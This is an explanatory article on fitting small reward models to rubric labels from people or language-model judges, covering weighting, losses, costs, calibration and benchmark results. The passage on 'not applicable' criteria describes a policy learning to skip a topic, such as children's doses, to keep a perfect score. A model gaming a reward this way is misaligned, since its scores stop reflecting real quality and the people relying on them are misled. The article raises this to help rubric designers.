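# Training a small reward model on rubric labels from people, language-model judges or both

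## What are rubric labels, and why train a small model on them?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, and developers of large language models use them to grade the models' responses and, increasingly, to train the models on those grades. A rubric label is the grade a labeller gives a response on one criterion, or the total or preference derived from such grades. The labeller may be a person or a second language model working from a grading prompt.

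Training can use millions of these labels. People cannot supply that many, and generating them with a large language model is slow or costs money. Developers therefore sometimes collect a modest number of labels once and train a small model on them to predict the rest. What the small model learns to reward depends heavily on who or what produced those labels.

### One question, two answers, five criteria

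Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how much over-the-counter ibuprofen to take for a headache, and the chatbot drafts two answers. The rubric below has five criteria. Their weights follow *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used them for medical and scientific questions. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and a pitfall, meaning an error the answer should avoid, 0.9.

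| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease to ask a doctor first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says when a headache needs medical attention | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending a second anti-inflammatory drug alongside | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 0.81 | 0.72 |

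The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For answer A that is 2.9 / 3.6. Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

The table holds ten marks on single criteria, two totals, and one pairwise preference, a label that says which of two responses to the same prompt is better (here, A). Adding the marks into totals loses information, and reducing the totals to a preference loses more. The preference alone doesn't show that B got the dose wrong. Another weakness of the totals is that an answer with the wrong dose still earns 0.72. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards that has not passed peer review, describes stricter schemes, including one that gives a reward only when the response satisfies every criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried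 replacing the sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, given by a language model that saw the whole rubric. This produced their best overall results but left no individual marks to inspect.

The chatbot is the policy, the language model that training pushes toward higher reward. At each step the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a language-model judge (judge for short), which is a language model prompted to mark or compare responses, or a reward model, which is trained to give a response a numerical score. Much of the literature uses "reward model" for both.

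### Writing, applying and predicting

A person or language model writes the criteria, a person or language model applies them to each response, and a small reward model learns to predict the resulting labels. People often confuse these steps, and the phrase "human rubric" is a common cause. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained on rubrics written by people scored 34.8% on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on rubrics written by a language model scored 35.9% when the model had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't. This comparison is evidence about who should write criteria, but not about human labels, because gpt-4o-mini applied the criteria in all three cases.

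Writing rubrics and applying them also grow at different rates as jobs. A rubric is usually written once per prompt, and a good one can take a lot of expert time. According to Snorkel AI's *The science of rubric design* (2025), a blog post from a data vendor, the makers of HealthBench picked 262 physicians from 1,021 candidates and ended up with more than 48,000 criteria; each rubric in PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can replicate research papers, took several weeks. Applying a rubric takes less work per item, but it has to be repeated for every response and every criterion. Rubric labels come from applying rubrics, and their quality is separate from the quality of the criteria.

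### What it costs to mark everything

If the policy writes 512 responses a step and each response is judged on 10 criteria, each step needs 5,120 verdicts and a run of 1,000 steps needs 5.12 million. A batch of 512 responses is not unusual. The run in *RubricEM* (2026) scored 256 attempts per batch, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt with a batch size of 96, which comes to 1,536 responses if the batch size counts prompts.

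If a person needs 30 seconds for each verdict, the whole run takes about 42,700 hours, or 21 working years of 2,000 hours each. Hiring more people shortens this only so far, because the responses for step 600 do not exist until the policy has gone through step 599. Each step would have to wait for about 43 person-hours of marking. These figures support Snorkel AI's view that human marking is impractical in any training loop with thousands of evaluated steps.

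Judges are far faster than people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sent the same 5,003 pairs of response and criterion to three language models from vendors' cheaper tiers and to Jev. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The table scales the measured costs and times to the imagined run, assuming both grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

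| Marker | Cost of 5,003 verdicts | Cost of 5.12 million | Time for 5.12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | $21,000 | 11 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | $4,300 | 75 days |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | $1,900 | 10 days |
| Jev | $0.063 | $64 | 8 hours |

These figures are rough. Most of the texts were short, so long medical answers or research reports would cost more. The times reflect 16 to 32 requests at once to the three judges on most of the material, and 8 at once to Jev. A developer with a higher rate limit could shorten them. A stronger judge such as Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise the cost of the run to about $63,000, at the price Rao and Callison-Burch recorded.

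Showing the judge the whole rubric at once saves money, because the judge processes a long response once instead of once for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this cut costs by about 45% with Luna and Gemini and by less with DeepSeek. *RubricEM* estimates from token counts that joint scoring saved it 60–70%. Joint scoring may also lower the quality of the judgments. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that batching judgments into fewer calls generally made them worse and less useful for training.

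The cost of a judge matters little in a small experiment. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge bill of about $12 for 50 training steps, using 402 prompts (a fifth of them held back for validation) with an average of 7.44 criteria each. In large runs, the judge is not always the main expense either. The main run in *RubricEM* used 10,368 hours on H100 processors. The case for a small reward model gets stronger as runs and responses get longer, and especially as developers repeat runs under the same kind of rubric.

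### What "lightweight" can mean

A developer who wants to avoid the large judge can run a smaller generative judge on local hardware. Like the large judge, it reads the criterion and the response and writes a verdict, and it needs no labels. Alternatively, the developer can train a model that outputs a number instead of a written verdict.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a very simple version of the second. They used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, as a frozen backbone, meaning that its weights stay unchanged. The backbone processes each combination of prompt, response and criterion once. A single linear layer, the only part that needs training, then turns the internal state at the last token into a probability that the response satisfies the criterion. GPT-4o produced all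 the labels, 3,766 marks on single criteria across 500 responses, for about $2.43.

On a validation pass, the small model took 0.081 seconds per criterion, while a generative judge with 8 billion parameters took 1.278 seconds. At those rates, 5.12 million verdicts would take roughly 115 hours of judge time instead of 1,800. In the matched training runs, cumulative judge time fell from 24.98 hours to 2.33, but the runs shortened only from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes. This was because the judge calls already ran in parallel, and the policy still had to write its answers and update its weights.

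At the price Xie and colleagues paid, having GPT-4o label the whole imagined run would cost about $3,300, which many developers could afford, but having people label it would be infeasible. Training a small reward model moves the labelling out of the training loop and reduces it to 3,766 labels, which one person could produce in about 31 hours at 30 seconds each. That makes human labels feasible for at least part of the data. It is harder to know whether 3,766 labels from people would teach the model as much as the same number from GPT-4o.

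"Lightweight" covers at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others:

- Few parameters in total. Qwen3-1.7B qualifies by current standards.
- Few trained parameters. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, start from a model with 8 billion parameters and train only 62.5 million, in 2.8 hours on one H100.
- Little computation per judgment, ideally one forward pass (one run of the text through the network) with no generated text.

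*RubriX* handles criteria with graded levels, each with its own description. The model converts every description into a vector once, stores it, and compares each new response with the stored vectors. A judgment takes about 28 milliseconds however long the descriptions are. A generative judge built on the same 8-billion-parameter model has to process the descriptions every time, so it slows from 32 to 516 milliseconds as they grow from 10 to 3,000 tokens. The speed advantage nearly vanishes when the descriptions are very short. Judging with a rubric that the model has not stored yet also takes about as long as a call to the generative judge. A larger model isn't always more expensive to use. The Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity that works like Jev, costs slightly less than Jev.

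Both *RubriX* and the model of Xie and colleagues need one pass per criterion, so a response with ten criteria takes ten passes. A reward model that predicts only the total could use one pass per response, or 512,000 passes in the imagined run. But rubrics often differ from prompt to prompt, and a model that never sees the criteria can learn only what rubrics of that kind tend to reward. If the model takes the criterion as input, it can at least attempt one it hasn't seen before.

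### From human comparisons to rubric rewards

Rubrics come from educational assessment. Teachers who give one overall grade tend to let a general impression influence every judgement, which is called the "halo effect". Marking separate dimensions was meant to limit this.

Trained reward models are older than rubric rewards and have a separate origin, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) is to train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model, which stands in for human markers. Researchers first applied the approach to control problems and later to summarizing text and following instructions, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. The labels were typically pairwise preferences from people.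 The reward model is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log-odds that one is preferred to the other.

In their 2022 work on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a language model critique and revise its own answers under a short list of written principles, and trained a reward model on the resulting preference pairs. The principles served as a loose rubric, and a model did the labelling. For mathematics and programming, researchers then took a different approach, because a program can check the answers and no reward model is necessary.

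Rubric rewards are meant to bring some of that precision to questions without a checkable answer. Gunjal and colleagues presented theirs in 2025 as an alternative to reward models trained on preferences, which in their view need many comparisons and pick up superficial features such as length. On HealthBench, their best variant achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a judge's unaided 1-to-10 rating. It still called a judge for every response. In 2026, researchers returned to trained models to do that judging, including *RubriX* and the frozen Qwen3-1.7B.

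A year earlier, a Snorkel AI post had raised the possibility of training a more lightweight reward model on labels from humans, language-model judges or both, but it offered no experiment comparing the three. Mixtures are already in use. The Decider's training data include human ratings of assistant replies from a public dataset, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that its released code also uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. The published description of the data does not give the number of synthetic examples, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what the Decider learned came from people.

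## How is a reward model fitted to rubric labels?

Fitting a reward model to rubric labels is ordinary supervised learning. A developer collects marked responses, trains the model to predict the marks, and tests it on responses it has not seen. The developer also has to make two less standard decisions: which number the model should predict, and how to combine marks on several criteria into one score.

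### From responses to a tested model

The developer first samples responses, usually several for each prompt. The responses should resemble what the policy will write and vary in quality, because if every response passes a criterion, the reward model has no examples of failure to learn from. A labeller then marks the responses against the rubric, and the developer turns the marks into targets, the numbers the model should output.

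The usual architecture, as Lambert describes it, is a language model with a linear layer on top, similar to Xie and colleagues' small model. The layer multiplies each number in the language model's internal state at the last token by a learned coefficient and adds up the results to give a single output, z. Training computes a loss by comparing z with the target, then changes the coefficients to reduce that loss. Only the coefficients change if the language model, called the backbone, is frozen. Training the backbone too lets the reward model fit the labels more closely, but it can also memorize them. Lambert says the most common safeguard is to make only a single pass through the data.

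The developer should hold out whole prompts for the test. Answers to the same prompt share much of their content, so testing a model on some after training it on others would overstate how well it does on new prompts. If the model is meant to handle new criteria, the developer should test it on criteria it never trained on. A good test result shows only that the model predicts the labeller's marks. If the labeller makes systematic errors, the model can reproduce them and still pass.

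### Four possible targets

A rubric for an answer about ibuprofen might have three criteria: the answer should state the correct dose (weight 3), use plain language (weight 1) and warn people with ulcers or kidney disease (weight 4). The same marks on these criteria can give four different training targets for the reward model.

| Target | Loss for one example | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
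| Yes/no mark on each criterion | −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)] | Which criteria the response passed | How narrowly it passed or failed |
| Graded mark on each criterion | (g − ĝ)² | Degrees of quality on each criterion | Disagreement between labellers, if the developer averages their marks |
| Weighted total | (S − Ŝ)² | Overall quality on a fixed scale | Which criteria cost the response marks |
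| Ranking of two responses by total | −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) | Which response scored higher | The size of the gap, the absolute level, and ties |

In the first row, t is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and p is the model's probability of a pass. The logistic function converts the model's output z into p, with p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the response passed, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.51 when p is 0.6 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Lambert describes the same loss for outcome reward models, which predict whether the solution to a problem is correct. These models are trained on a separate label for each response, so the developer doesn't need two responses to the same prompt.

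Graded marks, such as 1 to 5, are usually fitted by regression, where the loss is the squared difference between the mark g and the prediction ĝ. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the rubric's writers may not have meant. It also pulls the prediction toward the average, so a response that half the labellers gave 1 and half gave 5 is treated like one that they all gave 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, preferred yes/no marks because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. They dropped the 13.8% of their marks that were "partially", because it was unclear whether that meant 10% or 90%.

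Regression on the weighted total, S, is simple because the model needs only one output. But the model has to learn the same score for quite different failures. An answer that omits the warning gets 4 out of 8, and so does one that gives the wrong dose in confusing language. The model also learns the weights, so it needs retraining if the developer later decides that the dose should count for more. A model with a separate output for each criterion would need only a new weighted sum.

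To train on rankings, the developer compares the rubric totals of two responses, calls the higher one A and the other B, and uses the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the model scores the two equally and 0.13 when it scores A higher by 2. Rubric totals of 8 and 7 produce the same label as totals of 8 and 0. The loss was designed for comparisons that could go either way, with the gap between the model's scores expressing the odds, but there is no such uncertainty when a fixed formula decides every ranking. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the gap partly reflects how long the model was trained.

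One advantage of ranking is that it cancels anything that raises or lowers all the totals for a prompt by the same amount, such as a strict labeller or an unusually demanding rubric.

### Ratings against rankings

Until 2024, no public dataset had both ratings and rankings for the same responses, so it was hard to tell which trained better reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one. Human annotators, usually three to five per task, rated two responses on five attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. They then said which response was better and by how much, with no ties allowed.

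The team trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of the time in which a model should give the better of two responses a higher score. Regression on all five attributes reached 92.4%, and regression on helpfulness alone 93.0%. The plain Bradley–Terry loss reached 91.5%. Two variants also used the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

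- The margin loss, −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m), asks for a wider score gap when the preference is stronger. It reached 91.5%.
- The scaled loss, −m log σ(r(A) − r(B)), has the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often. It reached 92.7%.

Training first with the helpfulness regression and then with the scaled loss gave 93.7%. All these results lie within about two points of each other, so the choice of loss mattered less than the debate about it might suggest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the next dataset in the series, kept the scaled loss.

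When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the ratings missed differences that people could see. In early experiments by the same team, preferences computed from ratings also trained weaker Bradley–Terry models than preferences collected directly. Ranking responses by their rubric totals likewise computes preferences from marks, and it can't recover distinctions the marks didn't record. Fitting the marks is therefore the better default if a developer already has them, and the Bradley–Terry loss is more useful for labels that began as comparisons.

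A developer who has both preference pairs and attribute ratings can train one reward model on both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear layers on one backbone. One layer outputs a single score and learns from preference pairs; the other outputs several attribute scores and learns from human ratings by regression. The training loss is the sum of the two layers' losses, and the pairs and ratings don't have to cover the same responses. In one experiment, the team used reward models to pick the best of many sampled responses. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked worse than using the Bradley–Terry model, the one trained on pairs, by itself, because the attribute model was weak. The jointly trained model did better than both the averaged scores and the Bradley–Terry model.

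Zhang and colleagues also prove that a higher single score raises the minimum that the average attribute score can take, under certain assumptions, including that the two kinds of label broadly agree about quality. A response with a higher minimum can still have a lower average attribute score.

### Where the weights come from

Most rubrics have weights set by hand, either by the person who wrote the criteria or by a language model. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, use four levels of importance. Hand-set weights are easy to inspect and need no data, but they are guesses about trade-offs. Few experts could say exactly how much worse a missing warning is than clumsy language.

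The alternative is to estimate the weights from overall preferences. People compare pairs of responses without using the rubric, and the developer looks for weights that predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σₖ wₖ [pₖ(A) − pₖ(B)])

Here pₖ(A) is the probability that A passes criterion k. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but only the weights are unknown. With three criteria there are three weights to estimate, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a whole reward model. The fitted weights show what people reward in practice, which may not be what the rubric's author wanted. If readers find warnings tedious, the weight on the warning criterion could be near zero or even negative. A developer who considers the warning essential then has to decide whether to overrule the readers.

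Weights can also depend on the prompt. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. For a question about mixing cleaning products, weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness put the safer answer ahead, by 0.78 to 0.55. For a question about algebra, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 put the more helpful answer ahead, by 0.85 to 0.54.

ArmoRM is a reward model that learned such weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in two stages, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that was already a Bradley–Terry reward model, ran the training responses through it once, and saved its internal states. They then fitted a linear regression from these states to 19 kinds of rating, using standard statistical software on a CPU.

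The second stage added a gating layer, a small network that takes the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the 19 predicted ratings. The team kept the backbone and the regression frozen and trained the gating layer on pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, using only one graphics processor.

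Most of the 19 ratings rose with the length of the response, and weights that can't be negative would have passed this bias on to the reward. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r(verbosity)

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This assumes that none of the original correlation reflected quality, although a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. The adjusted rating may also still correlate with verbosity on responses unlike those in the reference dataset.

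ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. The ArmoRM paper credits the design, but the two added stages also used a lot of extra data, including ten preference datasets for the gating layer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the prompt-dependent weights.

### One rubric for all prompts, or a rubric for each

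ArmoRM has a fixed output for each kind of rating. This works when every prompt uses the same rubric, because output 3 always means the same thing and is trained on every labelled response. Rule-Based Rewards, a safety method from 2024, also used a short, fixed list of checks. Fixed outputs don't work when each prompt has its own rubric. The third criterion might be a warning about kidney disease for one prompt and the handling of empty input for the next, and no single set of coefficients can predict both.

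One solution is to predict only the total, without showing the model the rubric. The model then has to infer both the rubric's content and its strictness, because a response that scores 0.8 under a lenient rubric would score lower under a harsh one. Subtracting the average total for each prompt, or ranking responses within a prompt, removes the strictness problem.

The other solution is to make the criterion part of the input, as Xie and colleagues did. *RLBFF* tested the idea at a larger scale. More than 7,000 people had written short reviews of responses, and a language model, DeepSeek V3-0324, extracted criteria and yes/no marks from them to use as labels. The team kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the same response had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and the majority agreed with the extracted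 mark in 88.9% of cases.

The team then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response meets a given criterion. The reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which takes one generated token to compute. The table compares this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on human preferences over the same prompts and responses. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two responses.

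| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained and tested on one criterion, helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested with one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The main comparison, between the first and last rows, overstates the criterion model's advantage because the researchers gave it the criterion that best described each category of question at test time. The Bradley–Terry model received no such input. When the criterion model uses the same criterion for every question, its lead shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Much of the benefit of a criterion input thus depends on someone choosing the right criterion, which is what a prompt-specific rubric is supposed to do.

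In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to write that rubric. They used two copies of Qwen-3-8B, one to write criteria and one to judge responses against them. After a short warm-up on criterion marks from GPT-5-mini, they trained the copies one at a time, using only pairwise preferences. The judge marks each response in a pair several times. Each marking of the preferred response earns a reward if its total is above the other response's average total, and each marking of the rejected response earns one if its total is below. The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to rank the preferred response higher, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

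Comparing a marking with the average of several markings, rather than with a single one, makes the reward less noisy. Let Δ be the true gap between the two responses' totals, σ the standard deviation of a single marking (not the logistic function here) and n the number of markings of each response. If the noise is normally distributed, a marking of one response falls on the correct side of the other response's average with probability Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, this probability is 76% for n = 1 and 83% for n = 8.

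Qwen-3-8B averaged 57.3% accuracy across ten test sets when it was only prompted to write and apply rubrics, 69.3% after the warm-up and 73.1% after the training on preferences. Most of the gain came from the warm-up, which used a larger model's labels. The preference stage rewards only the ranking, so a judge that marks two criteria wrongly still earns the full reward if its marks put the preferred response ahead. A better ranking therefore doesn't prove that the individual marks became more accurate.

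Jiang and colleagues also compared policies trained with different scorers, using published results for ArmoRM. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions that change with each prompt, training with ArmoRM lowered the policy's score from 77.3 to 76.0, while training with RUBRIC-ARROW raised it to 80.7. This is consistent with the case against fixed outputs. But on InfoBench, another test of instruction following, the two policies scored almost the same, 83.5 and 83.6. The scorers also differ in age and training data, so the IFEval gap may not come from their design alone.

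### A tie that probabilities can break

Suppose that a model gives two answers to the ibuprofen question the following probabilities of passing.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Warns people with ulcers or kidney disease | 4 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Total from yes/no marks | | 8 | 8 |
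| Total from probabilities | | 7.3 | 4.7 |

If every probability above 0.5 counts as a pass, both answers get full marks, and a policy in training would learn nothing from the comparison. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.95 = 7.3 for A, and 3 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.55 = 4.7 for B. These are the totals the answers would receive on average if the probabilities are right. B scores lower because the model is less confident that it meets the criteria, which doesn't necessarily make it a worse answer. B might state the dose correctly in a sentence that is hard for the model to classify.

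A stricter rule, which rewards only answers that meet every criterion, would use the chance of passing all three. If the criteria were independent, this chance would be 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.68 for A and 0.23 for B.

RUBRIC-ARROW scores each criterion as P(true) − P(false), which ranges from −1 to 1. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the totals become 6.6 and 1.4 and the ranking stays the same. The log-probability difference in *RLBFF* also preserves the order on a single criterion. Adding these differences across criteria is riskier because they have no upper limit. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by 0.009 but increases its log-odds by 2.3, so one criterion with a probability very close to 0 or 1 could outweigh several others.

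Ties are common. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of responses from two benchmarks and compared yes/no totals with probability totals. As a control, they replaced the probabilities with random numbers.

| Benchmark | Result with yes/no marks | Pairs | Correct with probabilities | Correct with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | Tie | 140 | 98 | 63 |
| InfoBench | Correct | 312 | 305 | 160 |
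| InfoBench | Wrong | 36 | 5 | 12 |
| IFBench | Tie | 115 | 68 | 67 |
| IFBench | Correct | 255 | 234 | 130 |
| IFBench | Wrong | 74 | 13 | 38 |

Yes/no marks tied on 29% of the InfoBench pairs and 26% of the IFBench pairs. On InfoBench, the probabilities broke 70% of the ties correctly, well above chance. On IFBench, they broke 68 of 115 ties correctly, and the random numbers broke 67. The random result was lucky, since about 58 would be expected, but 68 is still weak evidence that the probabilities carried useful information.

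Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the random numbers overturned many correct decisions. That is a weak comparison, because a sensible random tie-breaker would leave those decisions unchanged. Yes/no totals with ties broken by coin toss would get about 78.3% of all InfoBench pairs and 70.4% of all IFBench pairs right. Probability totals got 83.6% and 70.9%. Using the yes/no totals first and the probability totals only for ties would have done slightly better, at 84.0% and 72.7%. A developer can build this tie-breaking into a training reward by adding a small multiple of the probability total to the yes/no total.

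### Missing and inapplicable marks

Some labels are missing when labellers skip items or when a developer merges datasets with different rubrics. Developers usually compute the loss only on the labels that exist. ArmoRM's training data came from eight datasets, which had 19 kinds of rating between them. A response from HelpSteer had only 5 of these, and the regression ignored the other 14. The team also rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and kept similar ratings from different sources separate. For example, the model had one output for helpfulness as rated by HelpSteer's human annotators and another for helpfulness as rated by GPT-4.

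Missing marks are a bigger problem when the model is trained to predict the total score rather than a score for each criterion. A response with marks on two of three criteria can still train the outputs for those two, but it has no valid total unless the developer guesses the missing mark.

"Not applicable" is different from missing, because the labeller checked the criterion and found it irrelevant. It is therefore natural to leave the criterion out of both the sum and the maximum. If the warning did not apply in the ibuprofen example, A would get 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. Counting the criterion as a pass would give 0.94, and counting it as a fail would give 0.44.

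Leaving an inapplicable criterion out of the score is safe if the prompt alone determines whether it applies, because the criterion is then left out for every answer. If it also depends on the response, an answer can avoid the criterion by not raising the topic. For example, under the criterion "any dose given for children is correct", an answer that gives a wrong dose fails, while one that never mentions children can still get a perfect score. A policy trained on this reward could learn to leave children out. The rubric should therefore specify how to score an answer that omits the topic.

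### Criteria that overlap

Rubrics often contain criteria that measure nearly the same thing, such as "is clear" and "is easy to follow". A response that passes one usually passes the other, so clarity counts twice. Overlap also makes fitted weights unstable. If two criteria always receive the same mark, weights of 2 and 2 predict preferences exactly as well as 5 and −1.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derived a correction from an upper bound on the chance of ranking a pair wrongly. The bound falls as this ratio rises:

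(Σₖ wₖ μₖ)² / (wᵀ C w)

Here μₖ is how strongly criterion k tends to favour the better response, and C is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which measures how much they err together. Overlapping criteria make the denominator larger. The best weights depend on μ, and estimating μ requires preference labels. The correction avoids the need for these labels by estimating the overlap from unlabelled responses and setting w = C^(−1/2) · 1, where 1 is a vector of ones. This operation is called whitening.

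Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. If three criteria have equal variances, and two are correlated at 0.8 while the third is independent of both, whitening gives them weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The correlated pair together then counts about 1.5 times as much as the independent criterion, instead of twice as much.

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the criteria, with GPT-4o as the judge. On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% with whitened weights. The difference between the last two is only three pairs. On about 10,200 human preferences, the accuracies were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7% in the same order, which is firmer evidence that whitening helps slightly. If someone notices that a criterion is redundant, removing it from the rubric is simpler than adjusting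 the weights.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual pass rates, so that about 60% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.6 pass. Answer B's total of 4.7 is its true expected total only if the model is calibrated. If responses with a predicted 0.95 on the warning actually pass 75% of the time, answer A's expected total is 6.5 instead of 7.3.

Developers usually check calibration by sorting held-out predictions into bands, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and comparing each band with its actual pass rate. They should do this separately for each criterion, because overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another when the results are pooled. If the probabilities are off, it often helps to replace σ(z) with σ(az + b) and fit a and b to held-out marks. If a is positive, responses keep their order on each criterion, but the order of their totals can change.

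Scores learned with the Bradley–Terry loss have no absolute meaning, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. As *RLBFF* points out, a score like −14.5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This does little harm when a policy learns from comparisons among its own answers to one prompt, but it matters when a developer sets a minimum score for all prompts or adds the score to another reward.

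Cleaning the labels can also damage calibration. *RLBFF* dropped partial marks and criteria that only some annotators had raised. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded pairs on which annotators diverged widely, about 10% of the tasks, and pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, another 22%. Such filters remove borderline responses along with noise. A model trained and tested only on clear cases may look well calibrated and still give 0.95 to a response on which labellers would disagree. The developer can check for this by keeping the disputed items in the held-out set, with every labeller's mark.

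## How small can the reward model be, and what is lost against a large judge?

Researchers have trained reward models with as few as 150 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the Qwen3-1.7B backbone. These can work when the task is narrow or when they are given a good answer to compare the response with. Over a wide range of prompts, models with billions of parameters do better in published comparisons. Judges that write out their reasoning do better still, unless the developer has millions of labels. Most of these comparisons test whether a model picks the better of two responses, so they are weak evidence about accuracy on single criteria.

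### Models with 150 to 400 million parameters

PrefBERT has 150 million parameters. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built it on ModernBERT, a bidirectional encoder, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. The encoder's internal state for each word depends on the words both before and after it. That suits classification, but the model can't write text the way a chatbot does.

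PrefBERT takes a reference answer and a response as input, without the question or a rubric, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It was trained by regression on about 19,000 responses, marked from 1 to 5, from two datasets, MOCHA and Prometheus. Li and colleagues describe the marks as human ratings, but the Prometheus project is known for generating its training data with GPT-4, so at least some of the marks probably came from a language-model judge.

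The team then trained policies on three sets of open-ended prompts, using PrefBERT as the reward. For comparison, they also trained policies with GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model 20 times larger and trained on 80,000 pairwise preferences, and with two older measures of similarity to the reference answer. GPT-4 scored each policy's answers from 1 to 5.

| Reward for the 3-billion-parameter policy | Average mark | Answers marked 4 or 5 |
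|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 53.2% |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | 3.37 | 40.7% |
| BERTScore (similar word representations) | 3.49 | 47.9% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 70.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 71.6% |

PrefBERT matched the larger model, GRM-Llama-3B, overall. It scored lower on questions from a Reddit forum (4.09 against 4.29) and higher on the other two sets. According to Li and colleagues, the policy trained with GRM-Llama-3B tended to write long answers, which GPT-4 may have favoured. The experiment didn't use a large judge as a reward, so we can't tell from it how much better one would have done.

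The reference answer also helps PrefBERT a lot. Someone has to supply one for every prompt, though it can be reused for every response the policy writes to that prompt. This is practical for a fixed set of training prompts but not for new questions from users.

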